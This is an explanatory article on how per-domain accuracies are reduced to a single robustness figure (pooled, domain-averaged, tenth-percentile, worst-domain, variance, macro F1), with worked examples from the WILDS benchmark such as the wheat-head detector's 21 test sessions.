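# Pooled, macro-averaged, percentile and worst-domain accuracy as measures of robustness across domains

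## What is being summarised when a model is tested on many domains?

Accuracy, the share of examples that a classifier labels correctly, is the usual measure of its performance. A model used in many domains has a separate accuracy in each, such as one per hospital for a tumor detector or one per camera for a wildlife classifier, and the highest and lowest can differ by more than twenty percentage points. Researchers who study robustness, meaning how well a model holds up when conditions change, usually reduce these accuracies to a single number before comparing models. They pool all the test examples, average the domains with equal weight, take the lowest or tenth-percentile domain accuracy, or measure the spread. Two of these measures can rank the same models differently, even when computed from the same predictions.

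### Domains and distribution shift

A domain is a set of data collected under shared conditions, such as data from one hospital, camera, region or user. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in which every example is labelled with its domain.

Ecologists monitor animals with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The wildlife dataset contains 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps, and a model has to identify the species in each photo from 182 options. The cameras differ in angle, lighting, background, vegetation and which animals walk past. In the medical dataset, a model looks at a small patch of lymph node tissue and decides whether it contains tumor. The patches come from five hospitals, which differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan their slides. In earlier work on similar data, staining appeared to be the main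 difference. In the third dataset, a model reads an Amazon review and predicts its star rating, and the domain is the person who wrote the review. Reviewers differ in how they turn opinions into stars; for example, one gave five stars to shoes whose color "fades very quickly".

In statistical terms a domain d is a probability distribution P_d over pairs of an input x and a correct label y. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the test data. Koh and colleagues describe both as mixtures of the same set of domains:

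P_train = Σ_d q_d^train · P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_d^test · P_d

The weight q_d is the probability that an example picked at random comes from domain d, and the weights add up to one. A model's accuracy on the mixture is therefore the sum of its per-domain accuracies, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time at a large hospital and 70% of the time at a small one. If the large hospital supplies 90% of the patients, accuracy on the mixture is 92.5%. If each supplies half, it falls to 82.5%, even though the model is just as accurate at each hospital as before.

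That example is a case of subpopulation shift, in which every test domain appears in the training data and only the proportions differ. In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from the training data, as when a company trains a tumor detector at a few hospitals and sells it to others. A developer facing subpopulation shift can list the domains in advance and measure each one. In domain generalization, the measured domains have to represent others that nobody has measured, and the quality of the summary depends on how well they do.

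Real problems often combine new domains with domains already seen in training. Koh and colleagues include a dataset of satellite images for identifying how a building or piece of land is used. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onward, so the years are new. Both sets cover the same five world regions, though with far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. A domain can also be so rare in training that it might as well be absent.

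### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from a different one. For camera traps, the ID test set contains held-out photos from the training cameras, and the OOD test set contains photos from other cameras. Most models in such comparisons are trained with the standard method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong predictions) over all training examples. The best-known alternative for many domains is group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which minimizes the loss on whichever training domain or group has the highest loss.

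On the tissue patches, Koh and colleagues found that ERM models averaged 93.2% accuracy on held-back patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a hospital outside the training data. The shift may not explain the whole difference, because some domains are harder than others. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads in photos of fields. The heads are harder to tell apart where wheat grows more densely, so a model would score lower there even if it had trained on those fields. To account for this, where the data allow it, they keep the test set fixed and compare a model trained partly on data from the test domains with one trained without any.

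Two of the benchmark's ten datasets have too little data per domain for that, so they are handled differently. In one of them, a model has to classify online comments as toxic or not. Here the units are groups, which are subsets of the data defined by an attribute, often together with the true label, such as toxic comments that mention a given religion. The "in-distribution" accuracy, 92.2%, is the average over the entire test set, and the "out-of-distribution" accuracy, 56.0%, is the accuracy in the worst group. The gap of 36.2 points, the largest in the benchmark, is therefore the difference between two summaries of one model's results.

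### The WILDS benchmark

The ten datasets form the WILDS benchmark, which appeared in 2021 and supplies many of the examples in later sections. Earlier tests of robustness mostly used artificial shifts, such as recolored digits or a change from cartoons to photos. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to find shifts that occur in practice. They kept only datasets on which the shift makes standard models perform much worse, so WILDS does not show how large such drops in performance usually are.

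The benchmark has no common summary. Its designers picked one figure for each dataset according to what they took to matter in that application, as these six show:

| Dataset | Task | Domain or group | What changes at test time | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Species in a photo | Camera | Unseen cameras | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumor in a tissue patch | Hospital | Unseen hospital | Average accuracy |
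| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads in a photo | Imaging session (place, time and sensor) | Sessions in unseen countries | Accuracy averaged over sessions |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Demographic identity in the comment | Weight on each known group | Worst-group accuracy |
| FMoW | Land use in a satellite image | Year and region | Later years, same regions | Worst-region accuracy |
| Amazon | Stars from a review | Reviewer | Unseen reviewers | Tenth-percentile accuracy |

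Macro F1, the metric for the camera traps, is the mean of the F1 scores for each species, not each camera. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of the model's "zebra" labels that are right) and recall (the fraction of the zebras that the model finds). Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because it gives rare species the same weight as common ones. The remaining four datasets cover cell images, molecules, poverty maps and code completion. A second version of WILDS added unlabeled data to eight datasets but did not change the labeled data or the metrics, so older and newer results are comparable.

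### Accuracy-on-the-line

If each model gets one ID figure and one OOD figure, a researcher can plot many models as points and look for a pattern. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) did this in *Accuracy on the Line* for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks. They trained the models on one distribution, then plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted distribution against its accuracy on the original one. In many cases the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. Models with higher ID accuracy had higher OOD accuracy, and OOD accuracy could be predicted from ID accuracy even where it was much lower.

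The line is straightest on a stretched scale. Miller and colleagues passed each accuracy through the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. On that scale 98% and 99% lie about eleven times as far apart as 50% and 51%. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ slope · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

with one slope and one offset for all the models. They offer a simple account of why this might happen. Picture two classes as two round clouds of points in a space of very many dimensions. The shift changes the distance between the clouds and their width, and pushes their centers some way in a random direction. A random direction in such a space is nearly perpendicular to the one direction that a linear classifier uses, so the push hardly affects any of the models. The other two changes multiply every model's probit-scaled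 accuracy by the same factor, and that factor is the slope.

How well a line fits the results depends on the dataset. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, and tested on a later reproduction of its test set, R² was 0.996, where 1 means every point lies exactly on the line. On the camera traps, it was 0.881 for models previously trained on ImageNet and only 0.536 for models trained from scratch. On the tissue patches, there was no linear trend. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the unseen hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the scatter.

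Where ID and OOD accuracy do fall on a line, a developer can pick the model with the best ID accuracy and expect it to be the best elsewhere too, without collecting labels at the new sites. Miller and colleagues present this as conditional on the shift. It also depends on how OOD accuracy is summarised, which is usually as a single number for the whole OOD test set. For their satellite images, Miller and colleagues instead used accuracy in the worst region, and the line still held, with an R² of 0.984. However, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a study of shifts in how labels are distributed across data sources, found no strong correlation between worst-group accuracy on ID data and worst-group accuracy on OOD data. That comparison rests on five training runs, which is weak evidence for the absence of a correlation.

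*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more serious challenge to the single number. It introduces OODSelect, a procedure that searches an OOD test set for examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. In one case, models were trained on camera-trap photos from three locations and tested on photos from a fourth. Over all 6,122 photos from the fourth location, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89, but on a subset of about 1,000 it was −0.77. The photos in that subset tended to show partly hidden animals or to be infrared, while the others looked more like the training data, with the animal centered and in daylight.

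In the larger chest X-ray case, the models were trained on four collections of X-rays, and the OOD test set was a fifth, with 71,433 images. Across models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the whole test set but −0.60 on 55,000 of the images, about 77%. This is possible because accuracy on the whole set is a weighted average of accuracy on the two parts. If models with higher ID accuracy do slightly worse on the large part and much better on the small one, their overall OOD accuracy can still be higher.

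A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues needed controls. They chose each subset using one set of models and checked it on others, and they found that random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The extent of the reversal varies a great deal. In a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it covered only 6% of the test images. The result is also easy to overstate. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, but a negative correlation shows only a tendency across models. It doesn't establish that the top model comes last or how many points the better models lose.

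*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audits the leading OOD datasets and finds that most still show this pattern. The paper attributes this to the datasets, arguing that they lack the shifts that would make a model less accurate for relying on misleading cues.

### From a table to one number

Testing on many domains produces a table with a row for each model and a column for each domain. One model is plainly better than another if it is at least as accurate in every column and more accurate in some. That may happen with five hospitals but is unlikely with hundreds of cameras, so ranking the models usually requires deciding how to weigh a gain at one camera against a loss at another. Every summary, including the plain average, contains such a decision and gives many different rows the same number.

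An average can hide large differences in accuracy between domains, even when there are only a few. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard network to tell blond from dark hair in photos of celebrities and split the test photos into four groups by hair color and gender. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy in the worst group was 41.1%.

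More recent systems show the same thing on a smaller scale. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares fake-news detectors on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, with nine topics as the domains. Two of them, DAMMFND and the paper's own EGMD, have nearly the same average accuracy, at 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracies on their weakest topics are 86.96% and 89.66%. A third detector, MMDFND, averages 88.65%, but the average alone doesn't show that its accuracy is 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science.

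## How is each summary calculated, and what does it say about the same model?

Every summary of a model's accuracy across domains starts from a list of its accuracy in each domain. Koh and colleagues published a complete list for one of their 2021 baseline models, a detector that finds wheat heads in photos of fields. They trained it with ERM on 18 imaging sessions in Europe and tested it on 21 sessions in North America and Australia. Its accuracy in the new sessions ranged from 16% to 50%, depending on the summary.

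### The wheat detector's 21 accuracies

The detector draws boxes around wheat heads instead of choosing a label, so its accuracy is not simply a share of correct answers. A box counts as correct if it matches the box around a real wheat head closely enough, meaning that the area the two share is more than half of the area they cover together. Each image then gets the score

TP / (TP + FN + FP)

where TP is the number of wheat heads the detector found, FN is the number it missed, and FP is the number of boxes it drew that match no wheat head. The accuracy in a session is the mean score of its images, averaged over three training runs. The breakdown by session covers 720 images, about half of the test set, because Koh and colleagues used the other half to train a second model for comparison. These are eight of the 21 sessions:

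| Session | Place | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraref_2 | Maricopa, US | 53 | 16.0% |
| Terraref_1 | Maricopa, US | 72 | 17.9% |
| UQ_1 | Gatton, Australia | 11 | 29.0% |
| UQ_11 | Gatton, Australia | 42 | 33.5% |
| KSU_3 | Manhattan, Kansas, US | 48 | 48.9% |
| UQ_6 | Gatton, Australia | 15 | 71.9% |
| UQ_2 | Gatton, Australia | 8 | 76.5% |
| Usask_1 | Saskatoon, Canada | 100 | 77.1% |

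The other 13 lie between 38.6% and 63.3%.

Let D be the number of domains, n_d the number of test examples in domain d, N the total number of examples, and a_d the accuracy in domain d. Sorted from lowest to highest, the accuracies are a_(1), a_(2) and so on up to a_(D). The formulas give these results for the wheat detector:

| Summary | Formula | Wheat detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy | Σ_d (n_d / N) · a_d | 47.9% |
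| Domain-averaged accuracy | (1/D) · Σ_d a_d | 49.6% |
| Tenth-percentile accuracy | a_(k), where k is D/10 rounded up | 29.0% |
| Mean of the worst tenth | mean of the lowest D/10 accuracies | 17.5% |
| Worst-domain accuracy | a_(1) | 16.0% |
| Cross-domain variance | (1/D) · Σ_d (a_d − domain average)² | 270 (standard deviation 16.4 points) |

### Pooled and domain-averaged accuracy

Pooled accuracy and domain-averaged accuracy are both weighted averages of the per-domain accuracies. Pooling weights each domain by its number of test examples, which is equivalent to scoring all the examples together. Domain averaging gives each of the D domains a weight of 1/D. The Saskatoon session has 100 of the 720 images, so its weight is 13.9% in the pooled figure and 4.8% in the domain average.

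Researchers often average over domains so that a few large ones don't dominate the result. For the wheat detector, this average is slightly higher than pooled accuracy. The two Maricopa sessions, where accuracy is below 20%, hold 17.4% of the images but make up 9.5% of the sessions, so they count for less when sessions are weighted equally. Leaving them out would raise pooled accuracy by 6.5 points and the domain average by 3.4.

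Neither average shows that any session is below 20%. Comparing the two doesn't help either, because they differ by only 1.7 points. Some algebra shows why:

pooled − domain average = ρ · (s_n / n̄) · s_a

Here ρ is the correlation between a domain's size and its accuracy, n̄ and s_n are the mean and standard deviation of the domain sizes, and s_a is the standard deviation of the accuracies. For the wheat sessions, the product is −0.15 × 0.68 × 16.4, or about −1.7 points. The accuracies vary widely but correlate only weakly with size. The largest session is the most accurate, while the next largest is the second worst. Without the Saskatoon session, pooled accuracy would be 43.2% and the domain average 48.2%.

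If all domains are the same size, s_n is zero and the two averages are identical, however much accuracy varies between domains. In the Amazon test set, each domain is one reviewer with exactly 75 reviews. The ERM baseline of Koh and colleagues averaged 71.9% on this set by either calculation, while its accuracy on individual reviewers ranged from 12.0% to 100%.

With many domains, each one has little influence on an equally weighted average. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on NICO++, a photo dataset with 360 groups. A model trained with ERM had an average accuracy of 85.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 35.3%. Raising that worst group to 85% would add 0.14 points to an average that weights all 360 groups equally.

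The weights in a pooled figure need not come from the test set. *Benchmarking Multi-Domain Active Learning on Image Classification* (Li, Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies ways of choosing which images to label for training. It measures accuracy on a separate validation set for each domain, then weights each result by the domain's share of the unlabeled training pool. This weighted average, called "ambient accuracy", estimates accuracy on data with the same mix of domains as the pool. Averaged over four datasets, one standard method had an ambient accuracy of 58.7%, a domain average of 57.4% and a worst-domain accuracy of 48.9%. If the validation sets had the same number of images for every domain, pooling them would give the domain average instead.

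The results also depend on what counts as an example. The pooled accuracy for wheat weights each session by its number of images. Weighting by wheat heads instead would make the Maricopa sessions matter much less, since they have 17.4% of the images but only 6.9% of the wheat heads in the full test set. The overall figure would change little, to about 48.2%. Scoring by image also affects sessions with many empty images, because an image without wheat heads scores 100% if the detector draws no boxes and 0% if it draws any. In UQ_2, the second most accurate session, 88% of the images are empty, so its 76.5% accuracy mostly measures how often the detector correctly draws no boxes.

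The choice of domain matters more. The 21 sessions come from four countries. If each country were one domain, with its sessions averaged, the domain average would rise from 49.6% to 55.9%. Canada's only session, at Saskatoon, would then have a quarter of the weight. The worst domain would be the United States at 39.6%, an average over six sessions that combines Maricopa with four much better sessions in Kansas.

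### The worst domain and the worst tenth

Worst-domain accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any single domain, which is 16.0% for the wheat detector. If the detector's accuracy within each session stays the same, its accuracy on any mixture of the 21 sessions cannot be lower than this, because a weighted average is never lower than its smallest component. It would fall to 16.0% only if all the images came from the worst session.

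The mean of the worst tenth uses a little more of the list. A tenth of 21 sessions is 2.1 sessions, so the calculation takes the two lowest accuracies in full and a tenth of the third:

(16.0 + 17.9 + 0.1 × 29.0) / 2.1 = 17.5%

Rounding to two sessions would give 16.95%, and rounding up to three would give 21.0%. The version with fractions is the lowest accuracy on any mixture of domains in which no domain has more than ten times its equal share of the weight. With 21 sessions, that limit is 10/21, or 47.6%. With ten domains or fewer, a single domain can have all the weight, so the mean of the worst tenth equals worst-domain accuracy.

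Both figures depend on when the researcher averages over training runs. The 16.0% is the lowest of 21 session averages, each over three runs. Finding the worst session in each run and then averaging those three values would give the same number or a lower one, because the worst session can differ between runs. The two Maricopa averages are 1.9 points apart, and accuracy in those sessions had standard deviations of 3.4 and 4.3 points between runs, so averaging last could lower the figure by a point or more.

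Worst-group accuracy is a minimum, so it can be calculated even when groups overlap, but not every formula above works in that case. For the toxic comments, Koh and colleagues combine eight identities with two labels to make 16 groups. A comment belongs to one group for each identity it mentions, so it can be in several groups or none. Weighting the group accuracies by size therefore no longer gives the pooled accuracy, because some comments count more than once and others not at all.

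### The tenth percentile when domains are few

The tenth percentile is the accuracy that about nine tenths of the domains reach or exceed. The formula in the table uses the nearest-rank rule, which sorts the domains from lowest to highest accuracy and takes the one whose position is the number of domains divided by ten, rounded up. For 21 sessions, this gives the third-lowest accuracy, 29.0%, which comes from a session with only 11 images. The Maricopa sessions rank below that one, so the result would be the same if the detector had found no wheat in them.

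There are other rules. Hyndman and Fan catalogued nine definitions of a sample percentile in 1996. Three of them round to a position in the list, and six interpolate between neighboring positions. NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, implements all nine. It also keeps four older options, which makes 13 in total by the count in *A level is not a rank* (2026), an audit of software that attaches error guarantees to predictions. The six interpolating rules all find a position with the formula

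position = 0.1 · (D + 1 − α − β) + α

and differ only in the constants α and β. A position of 2.6, for example, means 60% of the way from the second-lowest accuracy to the third-lowest. On the 21 wheat sessions, six of the available rules give these results:

| Rule | Position | Tenth percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest rank, rounding up | 3 | 29.0% |
| Linear interpolation (α = β = 1) | 3 | 29.0% |
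| Hazen (α = β = 1/2) | 2.6 | 24.6% |
| Median-unbiased (α = β = 1/3) | 2.47 | 23.1% |
| Weibull (α = β = 0) | 2.2 | 20.1% |
| Closest observation | 2 | 17.9% |

The results differ by as much as 11.1 points because the second-lowest and third-lowest sessions are that far apart. Linear interpolation is the default in both R and NumPy (*Reducing bias and variance in quantile estimates with an exponential model*, 2022), so most researchers probably report its result without having chosen the method. According to NumPy's documentation, the median-unbiased rule is probably the best when the shape of the distribution is unknown.

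The default, linear interpolation, agrees with the nearest-rank rule here only because there are 21 sessions. Without the Saskatoon session, the most accurate of all, there would be 20, and the nearest-rank rule would take the second-lowest accuracy. The tenth percentile would then fall 11 points, from 29.0% to 17.9%. Linear interpolation would use position 2.9 and give 27.9%, a fall of one point.

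With ten domains, the nearest-rank tenth percentile is the worst-domain accuracy itself, while linear interpolation gives 0.1 times the worst accuracy plus 0.9 times the second worst. If a model fails at one of ten hospitals, that hospital's accuracy determines the nearest-rank value but barely affects the interpolated one. With five hospitals, linear interpolation gives 0.6 times the worst accuracy plus 0.4 times the second worst.

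Choosing one position higher or lower as the tenth percentile hardly matters when many domains have similar accuracies near it. The Amazon test set has 1,334 reviewers with 75 reviews each, so each reviewer's accuracy can only change in steps of 1.33 percentage points. Many reviewers have the same accuracy, so moving up or down one position usually doesn't change the result.

A percentile of the measured domains also doesn't quite predict how a new domain will score. If a new session is drawn in the same way as the existing D sessions, and there are no ties, its accuracy is equally likely to fall into any of the D + 1 gaps in the sorted list. The probability that it falls at or below the value at position k is therefore k/(D + 1), as *A level is not a rank* explains. That is 3/22, or 13.6%, for the third-lowest wheat session and 2/22, or 9.1%, for the second-lowest. A developer who wants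 at most a 10% chance that a new session scores at or below the chosen figure should use the second-lowest accuracy, 17.9%, rather than the third-lowest, 29.0%. This still assumes that the new session resembles the old ones, several of which came from the same few places.

### Cross-domain variance

The variance measures how far the accuracies lie from the domain average. It is the mean of their squared differences from that average. For the wheat detector it is 270 squared percentage points, or 0.027 if accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 16.4 points and easier to interpret. Some researchers divide by D − 1 instead of D, the usual correction when the domains are a sample from a larger population, which gives a standard deviation of 16.8 points.

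The standard deviation squares each session's difference from the average, so it treats accuracies above and below the average alike. The two Maricopa sessions account for 38% of the wheat detector's variance, and the three most accurate sessions account for 35%. A standard deviation of 16.4 points could come from a few very bad sessions, a few very good ones or both. It also doesn't measure the level of accuracy, since adding ten points to every session's accuracy would leave it unchanged.

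### Averaging over classes: macro F1

"Macro" can refer to an average over domains or over classes. Macro F1, the main metric for the camera traps, averages F1 scores over classes, using the photos from all the test cameras together.

Suppose two cameras each take 50 photos of zebras and 50 of antelopes. One model labels every photo from the first camera correctly but only 30 of each species from the second. Another model labels 40 of each species correctly at both cameras. Both models have 80% precision and 80% recall for each species, so both have a macro F1 of 0.80, but worst-camera accuracy is 60% for the first model and 80% for the second.

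One could calculate macro F1 for each camera and then average over cameras, but most cameras record only a few species. Under definitions that set F1 to zero for absent classes, a model that correctly labeled every photo at a camera with five of the 182 species would have a macro F1 of 0.027 there. Leaving out absent species avoids this, but each camera's score is then an average over a different set of classes.

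There is a further problem with the name, because researchers use it for two different formulas. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages". If there are C classes, and class i has precision P_i and recall R_i, the formulas are

averaged F1 = (1/C) · Σ_i 2·P_i·R_i / (P_i + R_i)

F1 of averages = 2·P̄·R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

where P̄ and R̄ are the mean precision and mean recall over all classes. The benchmark's macro F1 is the averaged F1.

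The difference can be very large. Take a test set with 100 zebras and 10,100 antelopes, and a model that labels all the zebras correctly but also labels 10,000 of the antelopes as zebras. These are the counts in one of the examples that Opitz and Burst use, with animals added:

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0196 |
| Antelope | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
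| Mean | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.0196 |

Averaged F1 is the mean of the last column, 0.0196. F1 of averages is calculated from mean precision and mean recall, and comes to 0.505. The model is right on 200 of 10,200 photos, about 2%. F1 of averages is high because the recall for zebras raises mean recall and the precision for antelopes raises mean precision, although the model doesn't score well on both measures for either animal.

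Opitz and Burst prove that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. The difference can approach 0.5. In one of their examples, a bias toward one class raises F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48, so the two metrics rank the pair of classifiers in opposite orders. They also tested random guessing on 1,000 datasets with two classes, one of which made up 95% of the data. The highest averaged F1 was about 0.41, and the highest F1 of averages was about 0.56.

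Differences of that size occur only when a classifier's errors are heavily skewed in one direction. With less skewed errors, the simulations gave gaps of up to two percentage points, which could still change the ranking of models with similar scores. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers to state which formula they use.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) traces F1 of averages back to at least 2009 and lists several later papers that use it. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021), for instance, defines "Macro F1" this way. Two papers that report macro F1 on the same camera traps may therefore have calculated different things. *A Closer Look* also points out that F1 of averages cannot be split into one contribution per class, so a researcher can't trace a low score back to individual species by reading their F1 scores.

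## What does each summary assume about where the model will be used?

A developer usually wants a single accuracy figure to predict how a model will do in use, where the mix of domains may differ from the mix in the test set. Pooled accuracy is correct if the domains appear in the same proportions as in the test set, and the domain average is correct if they all appear equally often. Worst-domain accuracy is correct if every input comes from the domain where the model does worst. The tenth percentile instead estimates the accuracy that one new domain in ten will fall below.

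### Mixtures of domains

If a model's accuracy in each domain stays the same, its accuracy in use is Σ_d q_d · a_d, where q_d is the share of future examples that come from domain d and a_d is the model's accuracy in that domain. Pooled accuracy sets q_d to the domain's share of the test set. It is a good forecast if the test examples arrived in the same way as future ones will, as when a company tests its model on a month of requests from its existing customers.

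Each domain's share of a benchmark often depends on something other than where the model will be used. In the wildlife dataset, the number of photos per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. For the tissue patches, Koh and colleagues kept almost every patch that contained tumor and then drew an equal number of normal patches, so a hospital's share of the data depends on how much tumor its slides contain.

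That balancing also affects accuracy within each hospital. Half of the patches contain tumor, whereas real slides usually have far more of one class than the other. Suppose a model is right on 60% of tumor patches and 80% of normal ones. Its accuracy is 70% on the balanced data but would be 78% if a tenth of the patches contained tumor. A forecast based on per-domain accuracies therefore assumes that the mix of labels in each domain stays the same too.

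The domain average sets every q_d to 1/D, which assumes that the next example is equally likely to come from any domain. It also estimates the expected accuracy in a new domain, if the tested domains are a random sample of those where people will use the model. A wheat breeder with one field to survey would want that estimate. A company that runs the detector on every customer's images would care more about the total number of errors, which depends on how many images each customer sends.

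Worst-domain accuracy requires no guess about the proportions, because it is the minimum over all possible weights. A developer who can rule out a mixture made up entirely of the worst domain can limit the weight on each domain to c times its equal share:

minimize Σ_d q_d · a_d, with 0 ≤ q_d ≤ c/D and Σ_d q_d = 1

The solution gives the worst domain as much weight as the limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to one. With c = 1, all the weights have to be equal, so the result is the domain average. With c = D, it is worst-domain accuracy. With c = 10, it is the mean of the worst tenth. For the wheat detector and its 21 sessions, the results are:

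| Limit, as a multiple of the equal share | Largest weight on one session | Lowest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 49.6% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 36.7% |
| 5 | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 17.5% |
| 21 | 100% | 16.0% |

Letting the sessions' shares double can lower accuracy by about 13 points, the largest drop of any step, while going from a limit of 10 to no limit lowers it by only 1.5. In finance, the mean of the worst outcomes is called "conditional value at risk", and its equivalence to the worst case under limited reweighting is well known. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) prove this equivalence for domains in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*. The mean loss in the worst share 1 − α of domains equals the highest mean loss under any reweighting that multiplies a domain's probability by at most 1/(1 − α). For the worst tenth, α is 0.9 and the limit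 is 10.

The tenth percentile doesn't fit this scheme, because it is not the lowest accuracy over any set of mixtures. With 20 domains, the nearest-rank tenth percentile is the second-lowest accuracy. Suppose model A is right 20% of the time in domain 1 and 90% of the time in every other domain, and model B has the same accuracies except that its 20% is in domain 2. Both have a tenth percentile of 90%.

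Suppose a coin flip decides which of the two models labels each example. On any mixture, the accuracy of this combination is halfway between the accuracies of A and B. Its minimum over a set of mixtures therefore can't be lower than the average of their two minimums, so if such a minimum is 90% for both models, it must be at least 90% for the combination. But the combination is right only 55% of the time in domains 1 and 2, which makes its tenth percentile 55%. Each model's one bad domain, however bad, has no effect on that model's tenth percentile, while the combination's two mediocre domains lower its tenth percentile.

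### Percentiles as statements about new domains

Eastwood and colleagues give percentiles a meaning of their own by treating domains as random draws. They assume a probability distribution Q over all the domains a model might meet, such as the hospitals that could buy it. The risk R_d(f) is the average loss of model f in domain d. Since the domain is random, so is the risk. In their terms, a model generalizes with risk t at level α if

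Pr (R_d(f) ≤ t) ≥ α, for a domain d drawn from Q

and the smallest t that satisfies this is the α-quantile of the risk. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, and the 0.9-quantile is one minus the tenth-percentile accuracy. The standard model for Amazon reviews had a tenth-percentile accuracy of 53.8%. On this reading, its error rate on a new reviewer will be 46.2% or less with a probability of about 0.9.

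The level α sets how cautious the summary is. At α = 1, it is the worst case among domains that have some chance of occurring. At α = 0.5, it is the median, which equals the average only if the distribution isn't skewed. For a standard model on the 48 test cameras in the wildlife dataset, Eastwood and colleagues report a mean loss of 1.31, a median of 0.76, a 0.9-quantile of 2.73 and a worst-camera loss of 5.25. They argue that a model can have good average performance and still do badly on many domains, while the worst case is too cautious because it is unlikely to happen. They therefore also propose training models to minimize a chosen quantile.

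This reading requires test domains that represent future ones. Formally, both must be independent draws from the same Q, which Eastwood and colleagues say is rarely true. Hospitals, for example, are not independent because they share funders and service providers. They suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, collecting labeled data from each, training at the desired α and deploying the model to all US hospitals. They admit this would be slow and expensive, and that newly opened hospitals could still cause problems. Hospitals that agree to supply labels may also differ from those that refuse.

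The camera traps come fairly close to this ideal, because Koh and colleagues assigned cameras at random to the training, validation and test sets. The test cameras therefore represent the others in the same collection. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may still be harder than the training ones, since test domains in WILDS tend to be. With random assignment, though, any such difference would be due to chance, which is quite possible with only 48 test cameras.

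The wheat sessions are a much poorer sample, since the training and test sessions are on different continents. The 21 test sessions come from only seven places, and nine were in Gatton, Australia. A low percentile over these sessions is weak evidence of what share of the world's wheat fields a model would do poorly on. Other benchmarks have too few domains for percentiles to mean much, so Eastwood and colleagues report only averages on five image datasets with four or six domains each.

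A percentile over domains also counts domains, not people or images. If the model failed at the largest tenth of hospitals, far more than a tenth of patients could be affected.

### The reasons behind the WILDS metrics

Koh and colleagues chose a metric for each dataset based on what its users would need. The link to use is most direct in their code completion dataset, where they score models only on the names of classes and methods because programmers ask for these most often.

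For the camera traps, the weights reflect importance instead of frequency. Endangered species are rare and matter most to ecologists, but common species fill most of the photos, and about a third of the photos contain no animal. The choice of weights greatly affects the measured drop in performance on new cameras. The standard model's average accuracy fell from 75.7% on the training cameras to 71.6% on the new ones, while its macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Some of that difference may come from the test sets, since macro F1 averages over whichever species appear in each set. Macro F1 also pools photos from all cameras, so using it doesn't require assuming that an ecologist is equally likely to use each camera.

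For the satellite images, Koh and colleagues wanted a model that works in every region, including those with little data. Average accuracy on the later images was 53.0%, but it was 32.3% in Africa and between 55.4% and 59.1% in the other four regions. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because Oceania also has few images and had the highest accuracy. Earlier results would not have led a developer to worry about Africa, because the same model's accuracy there on test images from before 2013 was 69.1%, higher than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. Reporting the lowest regional accuracy reveals such a change without anyone having to name the vulnerable region in advance.

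The poverty maps need a different kind of minimum because the model predicts a number, the household wealth of African villages and towns, from satellite images. The usual metric is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth. Urban areas are richer than rural ones, so a model can achieve a high overall correlation mostly by telling the two apart, even if it predicts wealth poorly within each group. Koh and colleagues therefore calculate the correlation separately for urban and rural areas and report the lower one. Correlation is not an average over examples, so the overall figure isn't a weighted average of the two and can be higher than both.

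The poverty metric also contains an average. Koh and colleagues run the test five times, each time holding out different countries from the 23 in the data, and average the results. The standard model scored 0.45. This metric assumes that the model has to serve both urban and rural areas, but it treats the countries as interchangeable examples of places where someone might use the model.

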